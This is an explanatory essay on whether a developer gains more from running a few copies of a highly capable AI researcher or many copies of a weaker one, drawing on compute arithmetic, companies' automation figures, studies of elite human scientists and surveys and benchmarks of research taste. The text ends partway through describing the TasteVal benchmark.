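# Few capable AI researchers against many weaker copies in automated AI research

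## Number, speed and quality of AI researchers

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the science and engineering that improve AI systems. People at the leading companies still direct this work, but AI models now write code for them, run experiments and fix failures, and some companies aim to hand over much more of the work to them. A developer with such models must decide whether to use its computing power to run a few copies (running instances) of a very capable model or many copies of a weaker one that needs less of it to run.

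Suppose developer A has a tenth of the computing power of its rival, developer B, but a more capable model. B can run many more copies, while each of A's copies does better research. If the number of copies determines whose algorithms improve faster, B will pull ahead, and chip counts are a fair guide to who will lead. But if the quality of each copy matters enough, A can stay ahead for as long as it has the better model.

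### What the terms mean

Number is how many copies run at once. More copies help most when the work splits into independent pieces. For example, 500 copies can test 500 combinations of training settings in about the time one copy needs to test one, provided there are enough chips to run the tests at once.

Serial speed is how fast one copy gets through steps that must come one after another. Debugging a training run often involves such steps. The copy reads the error log, guesses at the cause, changes the code, restarts the run and reads the next log. Another copy can't start the tenth round until the ninth is finished. A copy that thinks twice as fast halves the thinking time in each round, but it waits just as long for the run itself.

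Quality is how good one copy's research is at a given speed. For example, two copies working equally fast might get the same disappointing result from a small experiment. One drops the idea, while the other notices that a fault in the data explains the result, fixes the fault and finds that the method works. A large part of quality is research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results.

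The division goes back to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three forms of greater-than-human intellect. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom thought the collective form was strongest on problems that are easy to break into parts. His example of a difference in quality is the gap between humans and other animals, which he attributed to more than the processing power of their brains. He also argued that each form could eventually create the others. So B can set its many copies to work on building a better model, but in a race the time this takes may decide the outcome.

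Speed and number can partly substitute for each other. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives a guess at what a developer might have once its research no longer needs people: 20,000 copies, each working at 50 times human speed and about as good as the tenth-best human AI research scientist. Multiplying copies by speed gives the labour of a million human researchers, but a million researchers at ordinary speed would be a weaker workforce. One copy at 50 times the speed can do the separate jobs of 50 people in turn, but 50 people cannot get through a chain of dependent steps 50 times faster than one person.

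The factor of 50 comes from multiplying four guesses: 3 for working round the clock, 5 for direct speed, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for varying the computing power per task or switching to a cheaper, faster model. The product is 60, which the author rounds down. The estimate does not isolate serial speed, because coordination is a property of the group rather than of any one copy. The author calls the whole exercise speculative.

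Quality has no natural unit. A Redwood Research essay considers measuring it by rank among human professionals, so that moving from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 100th-best is a tenfold gain. For a model already level with the best human, another tenfold gain would be like choosing the best person from ten Earths. The essay also considers standard deviations, which measure how far someone is from the middle of a profession. In a field of two million people where ability follows a bell curve, a person three standard deviations above the middle ranks about 2,700th, and five standard deviations is just beyond the best person in the field. The author prefers standard deviations overall but suspects that they predict overly fast progress near the top of the human range. Comparing a few capable copies with many weaker ones requires knowing how much more research a better-ranked copy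 would produce, and neither scale shows this.

### Computing power, copies and effective compute

The number of copies follows from simple division:

number of copies = inference compute ÷ compute per copy

Inference compute is the computing power a developer uses to run models, here the AI researchers. With a fixed amount of it, a developer can run fewer copies of a model if the model is larger or generates text faster. A common approximation is that generating each token, which is a word or a piece of one, takes two arithmetic operations per active parameter. In a hypothetical example, a model with 100 billion active parameters that produces 50 tokens a second needs about 10 trillion operations a second. A developer with a million trillion operations a second available could run 100,000 copies of it, or 10,000 copies of a model ten times larger at the same speed. The approximation leaves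 out the extra compute needed to handle long documents and the inefficiency of real chips.

If A and B devote the same share of their computing power to running copies, and each copy needs the same amount at both, B runs ten times as many. If each copy of A's better model needs three times as much computing power, B runs thirty times as many. A better model does not necessarily need more computing power per copy, since better training can improve a model without making it larger. Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, can also close part of the gap in the number of copies.

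A developer needs compute to run copies of an AI researcher, to run the experiments that human and AI researchers design, and to train the next model, which may take a very large amount. If it used all its compute on copies, it would have many researchers but no compute for their experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's researchers use AI, calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

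OpenAI also published rare data on how readily a laboratory reallocates its chips. In August 2026 it placed security restrictions on work with Astra, its most advanced model. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of that fall. The chips moved between classes of model, so the episode is only indirect evidence about the split between copies and experiments that concerns A and B. It does suggest that developers rarely leave spare computing power idle, and that each additional copy uses computing power that could have run something else.

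Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If a developer uses five times as much computing power for training, and new methods reach the same performance with half the computing power, its effective compute rises tenfold, or by one order of magnitude. Redwood Research estimates that effective compute has recently grown by a factor of about 15 a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

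A developer can use a gain in effective compute to run more copies, faster copies or better ones. Redwood Research guesses that one order of magnitude might yield three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a quality gain of about 1.2 standard deviations, all together. Its median guess for the first year after full automation is six orders of magnitude. Compounded, with generous rounding, that turns the 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed into 20 million at 200 times. The quality guess rests partly on exams, where GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 with perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute, but exam results are weak evidence about research ability.

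The author gives two reasons why a developer would not put the whole gain into quality. Some work benefits from parallel effort and gains less from intelligence, and a developer in a hurry will want shorter training runs, which favour smaller models. On that view, even A would end up running a mixture of larger and smaller models.

### How far developers have automated research

All of this assumes that AI systems can do research on their own, but in late 2026 they do so only in part. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines automation as any use of AI that speeds up AI research, and full automation as AI systems driving the entire process. Redwood Research uses a more precise test, under which AI research is fully automated if removing all but five or ten people would slow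 progress by less than 5 percent. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have reached full automation.

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research staff hand these tasks to agents, which are AI models that work through many steps with software tools. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. But over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher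 by March 2028.

Anthropic published its own figures eleven days later. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The measure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means AL4, where the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. None of the research areas Anthropic measured were at AL5. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

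Having 30,000 agents is not equivalent to having 30,000 researchers, because an agent waiting for human input counts as a copy but does no research. According to Anthropic data described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input, and the share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes a similar point about OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays, which measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many people the agents could replace.

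These are the companies' own numbers, and Toner and colleagues had warned in January that the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". The best outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main results. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Much of AI's contribution came from researchers using models as assistants, with people still in control. Anthropic redacted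 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace METR's reasoning.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. By his summary, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could by default speed up further. Full automation therefore remains hypothetical, and so does a pure comparison between a few capable AI researchers and many weaker copies.

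In METR's informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, far above the factor of 1.9 for benchmark progress. Exaggeration may explain some of the gap, but some is expected because progress also depends on things that don't speed up when each person works faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that research labour would have to go about 5 times faster to double overall progress, and reads a statement by Anthropic as implying a figure closer to 40.

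The 12 was also double what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. The large reported gain came with a better model, as A would hope. But agents at Anthropic were also working many more hours over 2026, and the published figures do not separate the effect of better copies from that of more copies.

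## What studies of human science show about top researchers

Sociologists and economists have argued for more than fifty years about how much scientific progress depends on the best researchers. If a small elite is responsible for most of the progress, and AI research works the same way, that favours developer A's better model over developer B's many copies. Most of the evidence comes from physics, mathematics and medical research, and nearly all of it measures progress by counting papers and citations.

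### The Ortega hypothesis

The Ortega hypothesis holds that ordinary scientists drive scientific progress. Sociologists named it after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who wrote in *The Revolt of the Masses* that experimental science owed much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre". The rival Newton hypothesis, named after Isaac Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, holds that leading scientists build mainly on the work of earlier leading scientists and that most other research makes little difference.

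Ortega never proposed the hypothesis in this form. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, traced it to the sociologist Jonathan Cole, who set out the idea in his 1969 dissertation and first used the name in 1970. Ortega did not distinguish elite from ordinary scientists. He considered all modern scientists mediocre because they were specialists, and he wanted a cultivated minority to lead society. Hoerman and Nowicke also found that Cole had altered the quoted passage and given the wrong page number. Later authors repeated such errors, which suggests that some of them cited Ortega without reading the book. The tests that follow use citations as a sign that one scientist used another's work, so this is a small reason for caution about their results.

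### What citations show

In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested whether ordinary physicists lay the groundwork for important discoveries. If they do, important papers should often cite them. According to Nintil, a blog on science and how to fund it, the Coles took the most cited paper of each of 84 physicists and looked up who wrote the work it cited. Physicists at the nine top departments made up 21 percent of the profession and received 60 percent of the citations. Those with at least one award made up 26 percent and received 70 percent. Highly cited researchers received 43 percent, but this figure is partly circular because they were selected for being cited.

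Less important papers also drew heavily on the work of elite physicists. The Coles concluded that a relatively small number of physicists produced the work that later discoveries depended on, and they wondered whether the field could have fewer physicists without slowing its progress.

Around 15 to 20 percent of the work cited in important papers still came from scientists outside the elite, so these scientists might be necessary too. The Coles answered that they were easier to replace. In their view, few people could have done the work of Murray Gell-Mann, a leading theorist of particle physics, but many could have done the work of someone he cited once. Citation counts cannot settle this question because they don't measure how many people could have done a piece of work.

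One of the Coles later withdrew the suggestion that physics could shrink. In a 1985 study that Nintil also describes, Cole and Meyer looked at physicists whom American universities hired as assistant professors between 1963 and 1975, when hiring first rose and then fell. The share of productive physicists barely changed, though it should have dropped in the years of heavy hiring if universities always hired the best candidates first. Universities were evidently poor at telling in advance who would do well, since 45 percent of those hired between 1963 and 1965 received no citations over the next 11 years. Because the share held steady, hiring more people produced more good physicists. A developer that starts more copies of the same model gets no such benefit, because all the copies have the same underlying ability.

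Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, tested the Ortega hypothesis on a much larger scale. They collected about 870,000 papers from 2003 and the 9.8 million references in them to papers published since 1996. They sorted the citing and cited papers into six classes by number of citations, the highest being the top 1 percent. Under the hypothesis, top and middling papers should cite middling work equally often. Instead, top papers cited other top papers more than middling papers did, in all four broad fields they examined.

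The difference was large in the life and health sciences but much smaller in the social sciences and the physical sciences, which in this study include computer science. If the result applies to AI research at all, the smaller difference is probably the relevant one.

Authors might cite a paper because it is already famous. To check this, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which had hardly had time to collect citations when the 2003 papers were written. The results were similar. The check does not remove every effect of reputation, since a new paper may have a well-known author or appear in a leading journal.

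Other evidence also suggests that fame explains only part of the pattern. In the Coles' data, scientists who had won the Nobel Prize in physics in the previous few years averaged 42 citations in 1961, while those who were about to win it averaged 62, so the prize evidently did not create the citations. Nintil describes a 2013 study in which the economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues examined scientists who received a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The appointment had little effect on citations to papers that were already two or more years old, and added about three citations on average to papers from the year before.

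A harder problem is that scientists don't cite everything they use. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts, who criticised the Coles' work in the 1980s, pointed out that if a paper builds on ten earlier ones, later authors may cite only that paper, making the ten earlier ones look unimportant. Nintil replies that a full count of influences might be even more unequal, since most scientists who use PCR, a standard method for copying DNA, don't cite the paper that introduced it. Neither side has measured the uncited influences.

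Even complete reference lists would not show whether the top papers needed the ordinary work they cited. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that a notable share of the references in top papers went to middling work, and that nobody knows whether those papers could have been written without it. The citation tests are fairly good evidence that influence is concentrated, but much weaker evidence that a field could lose its ordinary researchers and still progress as fast.

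### How unequal scientific output is

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors with a given number of papers falls roughly with the square of that number:

authors with n papers = authors with one paper ÷ n²

If 100 authors in a field have written exactly one paper, Lotka's law predicts that 25 have written two, 11 have written three and only one has written ten. If nobody writes more than ten, the full count is as follows.

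| Papers per author | Authors | Papers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 11 | 33 |
| 4 | 6 | 25 |
| 5 to 10 | 13 | 85 |
| All | 155 | 293 |

If no author writes more than ten papers, about 8 percent of authors write 29 percent of the papers. The inequality grows if the limit is raised to 100 papers, with the 6 percent of authors who write at least ten accounting for 45 percent. The exponent of the distribution differs between disciplines.

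Publication records are similarly unequal. Ioannidis and colleagues (2014), as cited by Nintil, found that about 15 million scientists published something between 1996 and 2011, but only 1 percent published every year. That 1 percent accounted for about 40 percent of all papers and 87 percent of those with more than 1,000 citations. Many of them run large laboratories and put their names on work that others did, so the figures overstate their own contributions.

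*Publish or perish*, a statistical study of scientific productivity, describes two explanations for why some scientists publish much more than others. One, the "sacred spark", is that scientists differ greatly from the start. The other is that early success brings advantages that lead to more success. The second explanation would make it harder to predict the value of a better model from human data. If leading scientists publish more because they have better funding and more assistants, a better model would not produce more research unless it also received more computing power.

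Scientists who succeed do get more funding later. In a Dutch programme for young scientists, grant winners received about three times as much funding over the next eight years as unsuccessful applicants, and were twice as likely to become full professors. But Nintil notes that even applicants just above and just below the cutoff differed considerably in their earlier records, so the grant may not explain all of the later gap.

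Roberta Sinatra and colleagues tried to separate a scientist's own contribution from luck in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016). Their model of how many citations a paper collects in ten years is

citations = Q × p

Here p is the luck or promise of the individual project, and every scientist draws it from the same distribution. Q is a fixed number for each scientist and measures how well that person turns a project into a highly cited paper. With a p of 10, a scientist whose Q is 2 gets 20 citations, and one whose Q is 6 gets 60. To estimate Q from a publication record, Sinatra and colleagues worked with logarithms, so that one lucky hit would not dominate:

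Q = exp(average log citations per paper − average log p)

They found that Q stayed roughly constant over a career. A scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Scientists tend to have their biggest success when they publish the most, simply because they are making more attempts.

The formula gives a simple way to compare A and B. A higher Q improves every project, while more projects give more chances of a high p. If, for example, the logarithm of p follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 10 projects will typically have a p about 5 times the median, and the best of 100 about 12 times. If only the best result matters, going from 10 to 100 projects is therefore worth about as much as a Q 2.6 times higher. If every result adds to progress, it is worth as much as a Q ten times higher.

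So even in this simple model, the answer depends on whether progress comes from a few breakthroughs or from many small improvements. The model also assumes that a developer can recognise its best result and that luck varies between copies. But copies of one AI system may make the same mistakes, in which case running more of them adds fewer independent chances of success.

A scientist's Q could also stay constant because they kept a good laboratory, good coauthors and a strong reputation for thirty years, so a constant Q does not prove constant talent.

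### What happened when top scientists disappeared

Sudden deaths offer better evidence because they remove scientists for reasons unrelated to how their research is going. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. These "superstars" came from a pool of about 10,000 scientists selected for their funding, citations, patents or honours. The pool was roughly the top 5 percent of the profession, so most of its members were very good scientists but not geniuses on the level of Newton.

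The study followed 5,267 medical school faculty who had coauthored papers with stars who died, and compared them with similar scientists whose star coauthors had not died. It measured output by counting papers, with more weight for those in more highly cited journals. After a star's death, the coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The average star had 47 coauthors, so the combined loss, which a count of the star's own papers would not include, was roughly the output of two to four coauthors.

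The coauthors might have lost a colleague with particular skills, access to grants or a source of ideas. Close and recent collaborators suffered only slightly more than people who had worked with the star once or twice, years before, and the difference could have been chance. This suggests that missing skills were not the main problem. The loss was also no larger when the star had ties to the panels that award grants at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. But it was larger for coauthors who worked on similar topics, and for those whose star had produced heavily cited work. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas, though they were cautious about ruling out other kinds of influence.

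This is encouraging for A, because a very good researcher seems to make others more productive, and a good idea can reach every copy inside a company within minutes. It also gives A another reason to run a mix of larger and smaller models, since a few excellent copies might supply ideas to many cheaper ones.

The loss to coauthors may also differ from the loss to science. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined whole areas of research after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists, some of whom died after long illnesses, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). For each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, they used software to gather other papers on closely related topics, and treated the result as a subfield. Subfields averaged about 76 papers at the time of the death. They compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a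 star with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive.

The star's former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Collaborators had written only about a tenth of the papers in these subfields, so the total rose by 5.2 percent, although that increase may be due to chance. Within five years, the extra papers by others had made up for the collaborators' decline.

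The growth in papers by non-collaborators came from highly cited work. Their papers in the top 1 percent by citations rose by 38 percent, and those in the next 4 percent rose by 26 percent, while the number of ordinary papers hardly changed. Much of this highly cited work came from scientists in other fields, who drew on different earlier research. Other people with good ideas replaced the stars. This may suggest that no single scientist is essential, but it gives little support to the view that a large volume of ordinary work can take the place of an outstanding scientist.

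The study does not show that science as a whole gained from the deaths. The newcomers might have done equally good work in their previous fields, and the study did not measure what those fields lost.

Azoulay and colleagues favour the explanation that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leading figure who is still alive. They found little sign that the stars had used grants or journals to keep others out, but some suggestive evidence that close colleagues sometimes did so after the star's death. AI copies have no careers to protect, so this reluctance may not matter much for them. But a developer that relies on one model may still lack outsiders who bring in something different, if all its copies were trained on the same data and tend to use the same approaches.

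The economist Fabian Waldinger studied a much larger loss of scientists in *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016). From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Allied bombing later destroyed many university buildings. Some departments lost many scientists and others none, and bomb damage also varied, so Waldinger could compare the effects of losing researchers and losing facilities. He used data on physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria.

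When a department lost 10 percent of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the effect was still visible 30 years later. Losing 10 percent of its facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments eventually recovered. Losing star scientists was especially damaging because they had attracted other good scientists.

This comparison is poor evidence that A's talent matters more than B's chips. Departments could rebuild after the war, while A would be short of computing power throughout the race. Facilities also mattered less to a mathematician in the 1940s than chips do to an AI researcher, who cannot test most ideas without them. And much of the long-term damage came through recruitment, but a developer with a good model can start another copy without recruiting anyone, as long as it has the chips.

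Waldinger's results are also about departments. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their research in Britain or the United States, so German universities' losses were partly gains for universities elsewhere. In an earlier paper, *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he found no evidence that the scientists who stayed became less productive when their department lost good colleagues. This fits the evidence from star deaths, where working on similar ideas mattered more than being in the same place.

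### Measuring talent before a career begins

In studies of eminent scientists, it is hard to separate ability from the effects of their success. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule partly avoided this problem in *Invisible Geniuses* (2020) by using scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary school students. They tracked people who competed between 1981 and 2000 and measured how much mathematics they later published.

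Each additional point, out of a possible 42, was associated with 2.6 percent more publications and 4.5 percent more citations. A ten-point difference would compound to about 55 percent more citations. The difference was much larger at the very top. A gold medallist was about 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten mathematics programme.

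Some of this may reflect the opportunities a medal brings, such as a place at a better university. But the teenagers earned their scores by solving problems alone in a few hours, before they had any reputation as researchers, so this is the best evidence here that ability itself matters. It comes from pure mathematics, though, where researchers need little equipment, and AI research depends much more on experiments.

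The study also found that competitors from low-income countries had 34 percent fewer publications and 56 percent fewer citations than competitors from rich countries with the same scores. Many of them probably never got the training or research jobs they needed to use their ability. A better AI model would not face those barriers, but its research could be limited in a similar way if its developer had too little computing power for its experiments.

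### Small and large teams

The studies so far are mostly about quality. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans looked at number in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), which covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They wanted to know whether a piece of work had replaced earlier work or added to it. Their measure for papers uses three counts:

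disruption = (i − j) ÷ (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only its references. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, the score is (60 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.4. A score near 1 means that nearly all later papers cite the paper without its references, and a score near −1 means that nearly all cite both.

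Small teams produced more disruptive work than large ones. Large teams tended to develop recent and popular ideas, while small teams drew on older, less popular ones and more often changed the direction of later work. When the same people moved from smaller teams to larger ones, their work also became less disruptive, so the difference did not arise only because more original scientists prefer small teams.

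B's extra copies could still be useful for original work, because B can divide 10,000 copies into thousands of small teams. This leaves open whether adding copies brings falling returns overall. Team size also depends on the kind of project, since developing an established idea often takes more people than proposing a new one. One flaw in the measure is that it tends to give higher scores to papers with few references, because later papers have fewer of those references to cite.

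For an AI developer, much of the value may come from developing existing ideas anyway. A team that makes a known training method 5 percent more efficient is unlikely to disrupt the field, but it has still improved the model.

### From scientists to copies

Outstanding researchers are rare in all these studies. A university that loses one cannot make another, and a star can supervise only so many people, but an AI developer can run its best model thousands of times. The human evidence therefore understates, in one respect, the possible gain from capable AI researchers, because it shows the effect of a few stars among many ordinary scientists and never the effect of a workforce made up entirely of stars.

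The thousandth top researcher may add much less than the first, since routine work such as checking results may gain little from greater ability. The Coles thought such work was necessary but that many people could do it. The studies of human science don't measure how much of research is routine or how much a better researcher improves that part.

The gap between A's model and B's model might also be much smaller or much larger than the gap between a star and an average scientist. The human studies compare people near the top of a profession with others who have passed the same exams and won the same kinds of jobs. These studies can support the general claim that some researchers contribute far more than others, but they cannot show how much research one model does compared with another. For AI research itself, the most direct estimates come from surveys of people who work in AI laboratories.

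## Research judgement inside AI laboratories

AI researchers learn much of what they know from experiments, such as training a small model with a new method to see whether the method helps. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which accompanies the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, divides this work into implementation (writing the code, starting the run and monitoring it) and selection (thinking of experiments, deciding which to run first and working out what the results imply). Research taste is skill at selection. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI systems to master implementation first, because it is much easier to check whether code works than whether an experiment was worth running.

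*TastyBench*, a 2025 attempt to measure taste in AI models, separates strategic taste (picking the problem) from tactical taste (designing experiments and interpreting their results). A researcher uses strategic taste to decide to work on training data instead of model architecture, and tactical taste to find a low-compute test on a small model that shows whether new data would help a large one.

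### How taste stands in for computing power

Suppose a developer has enough experiment compute for 100 test runs a week. If one run in 20 leads to an improvement, its researchers find five improvements a week. Researchers with better taste might pick ideas that work one time in ten, and so find ten improvements with the same compute. The original team would need 200 runs a week, and so twice the experiment compute, to match them.

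A researcher with good taste gets more from each chip by picking better ideas, designing smaller runs to answer the same question, and stopping a run once the outcome is clear. They also recognise when an apparent gain is just noise, which can save weeks of building on a false result.

Faster coding stops helping once the copies write code faster than the chips can run it, because experiments then wait in a queue. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that making coding about 100 times faster would make algorithms improve only about five times as fast. Better research taste avoids this limit, they argue, because if every experiment is N times as valuable, progress is N times as fast, however long the rest of the process takes. This assumes that better experiments are available. A team already running the best experiments anyone could think of would gain nothing from more taste, and nobody knows how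 far current teams are from that point.

With a tenth of B's experiment compute, A would need its ideas to succeed ten times as often as B's to find as many improvements. This is more plausible the more widely research taste varies.

### Surveys of researchers

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as its best researcher and one where everyone was as good as its median researcher. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first version as in the second. The median for experiment selection alone was 3.25, which leaves a factor of about 1.9 for engineering if one median can be divided by the other. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 for the overall speedup before they saw the answers.

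A real company already employs its best researchers, so it would gain less from making everyone that good. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume it would get half of the 6.25-fold speedup in multiplicative terms, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5. Their 90 percent interval runs from 1.25 to 5. Copies of one excellent researcher would also share that person's blind spots, which Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" would slow progress by between 5 and about 70 percent.

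These numbers are weak evidence. Only eight people answered, all friends of the forecasters. None has seen a company staffed entirely by its best researchers, so they were guessing. They may also have credited talent with results that came from having more chips, much as funding and reputation complicate the evidence from other sciences.

Taste may also come partly from practice. A researcher who has run hundreds of training experiments has seen many ideas fail, and a developer could likewise train a model on the results of its own past experiments. In that case B's extra chips would gradually improve its taste, and A's advantage would shrink. *TastyBench* lists as open questions how much experience models need compared with people to learn taste, and whether their taste goes out of date as a field changes.

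Kokotajlo and Lifland also use the survey to guess how much AIs better than the best human researchers would speed up progress. They imagine an AI whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median. On their assumptions, it would multiply progress by 3.25 squared, or about 10, compared with an AI that only matched the best human. They doubt that humans are close to the limit because they see no sign that differences in ability level off among the best researchers. They call this reasoning highly speculative. If they are right, the gap between A's model and B's could be larger than any gap between two people in the same laboratory.

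### Taste in the AI Futures Model

AI Futures (2025), the group behind AI 2027, later built a more detailed model of how AI research might speed up. In the model, automated coding lets a developer implement experiments faster, while better research taste gets more value from each one. As coding improves, compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck, so most further acceleration has to come from taste. In the fastest scenarios, better taste alone makes each doubling of AI capabilities take less time than the last, which the group calls a "taste-only singularity". This happens if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

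The model has taste grow exponentially with ability, by a factor of 3.7 over about three standard deviations:

taste relative to the median = 3.7^(s ÷ 3)

Here s is how many standard deviations a researcher is above the median, and each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.55. At nine standard deviations, far beyond any human, the formula gives taste about 50 times the median. The full model caps taste, so its curve bends below the formula's.

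The model's developers compared this shape with a survey of 12 people. If growth is exponential, one standard deviation should be worth as much between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top, so the ratio between the two should be 1. The median ratio in the survey was 1.01 assuming a profession of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 assuming 100. But the respondents were estimating differences that nobody has measured, and their answers cannot show what happens beyond the best human.

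The model also calculates a company's taste as the average across its researchers. Three people with 3.7 times the median taste in a company of 1,000 therefore account for only about 1 percent of the total, even if they decide what the other 997 work on. The developers accept that averaging may understate the contribution of such people, and they planned to replace it but ran out of time. Correcting this would probably favour A, whose best copies could choose the direction for everything else it runs.

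AI Futures warns that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Until recently, those guesses included nearly everything about AI systems' research taste.

### How well models judge proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models can tell good research proposals from bad ones. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Each researcher scored proposals alone, discussed them with a partner and then revised the scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one at least two points higher than the other. A model has to pick the proposal the researcher preferred.

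Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice about 77 percent of the time. Models agreed with it between 41 and 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. With only 92 pairs, guessing could score anywhere from about 40 to 60 percent, so most of the models may have had no skill at the task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, rising from 48 percent with little thinking to 60 percent with the most. It was the only model that improved with more thinking in both versions of the test. This may mean that extra inference compute improves judgement only if the model is good enough to use it.

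The gap between 60 and 77 percent probably exaggerates the difference between models and people. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time. The 77 percent applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for clear and confident preferences. The researchers had also talked to a partner, while the models had not. The models tended to favour proposals that closely answered the question behind them, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on 18 affected pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

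The benchmark also measures agreement with ten researchers in one field. Nobody carried out the proposals, so it is unknown whether the ones these researchers preferred would have produced better research.

*TastyBench* used citations instead of opinions, ranking 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gathered them. It then showed models summaries of two papers at a time, with the results left out, and asked which project to pursue. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. But no humans took the test, and every paper already had at least 20 citations, so there were few bad ideas to reject. Human experts might have done just as badly, since peer reviewers are better at separating weak papers from average ones than good papers from great ones. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

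### Taste measured in chip hours

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured taste by what experiments achieved. They gave each model eight research problems, in areas such as selecting training data and training small language models, with 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip for each attempt. The model under test only described experiments and interpreted the results. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code for every participant, so coding skill did not affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. Their measure is

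taste = expert's chip hours to reach a score ÷ model's chip hours to reach the same score

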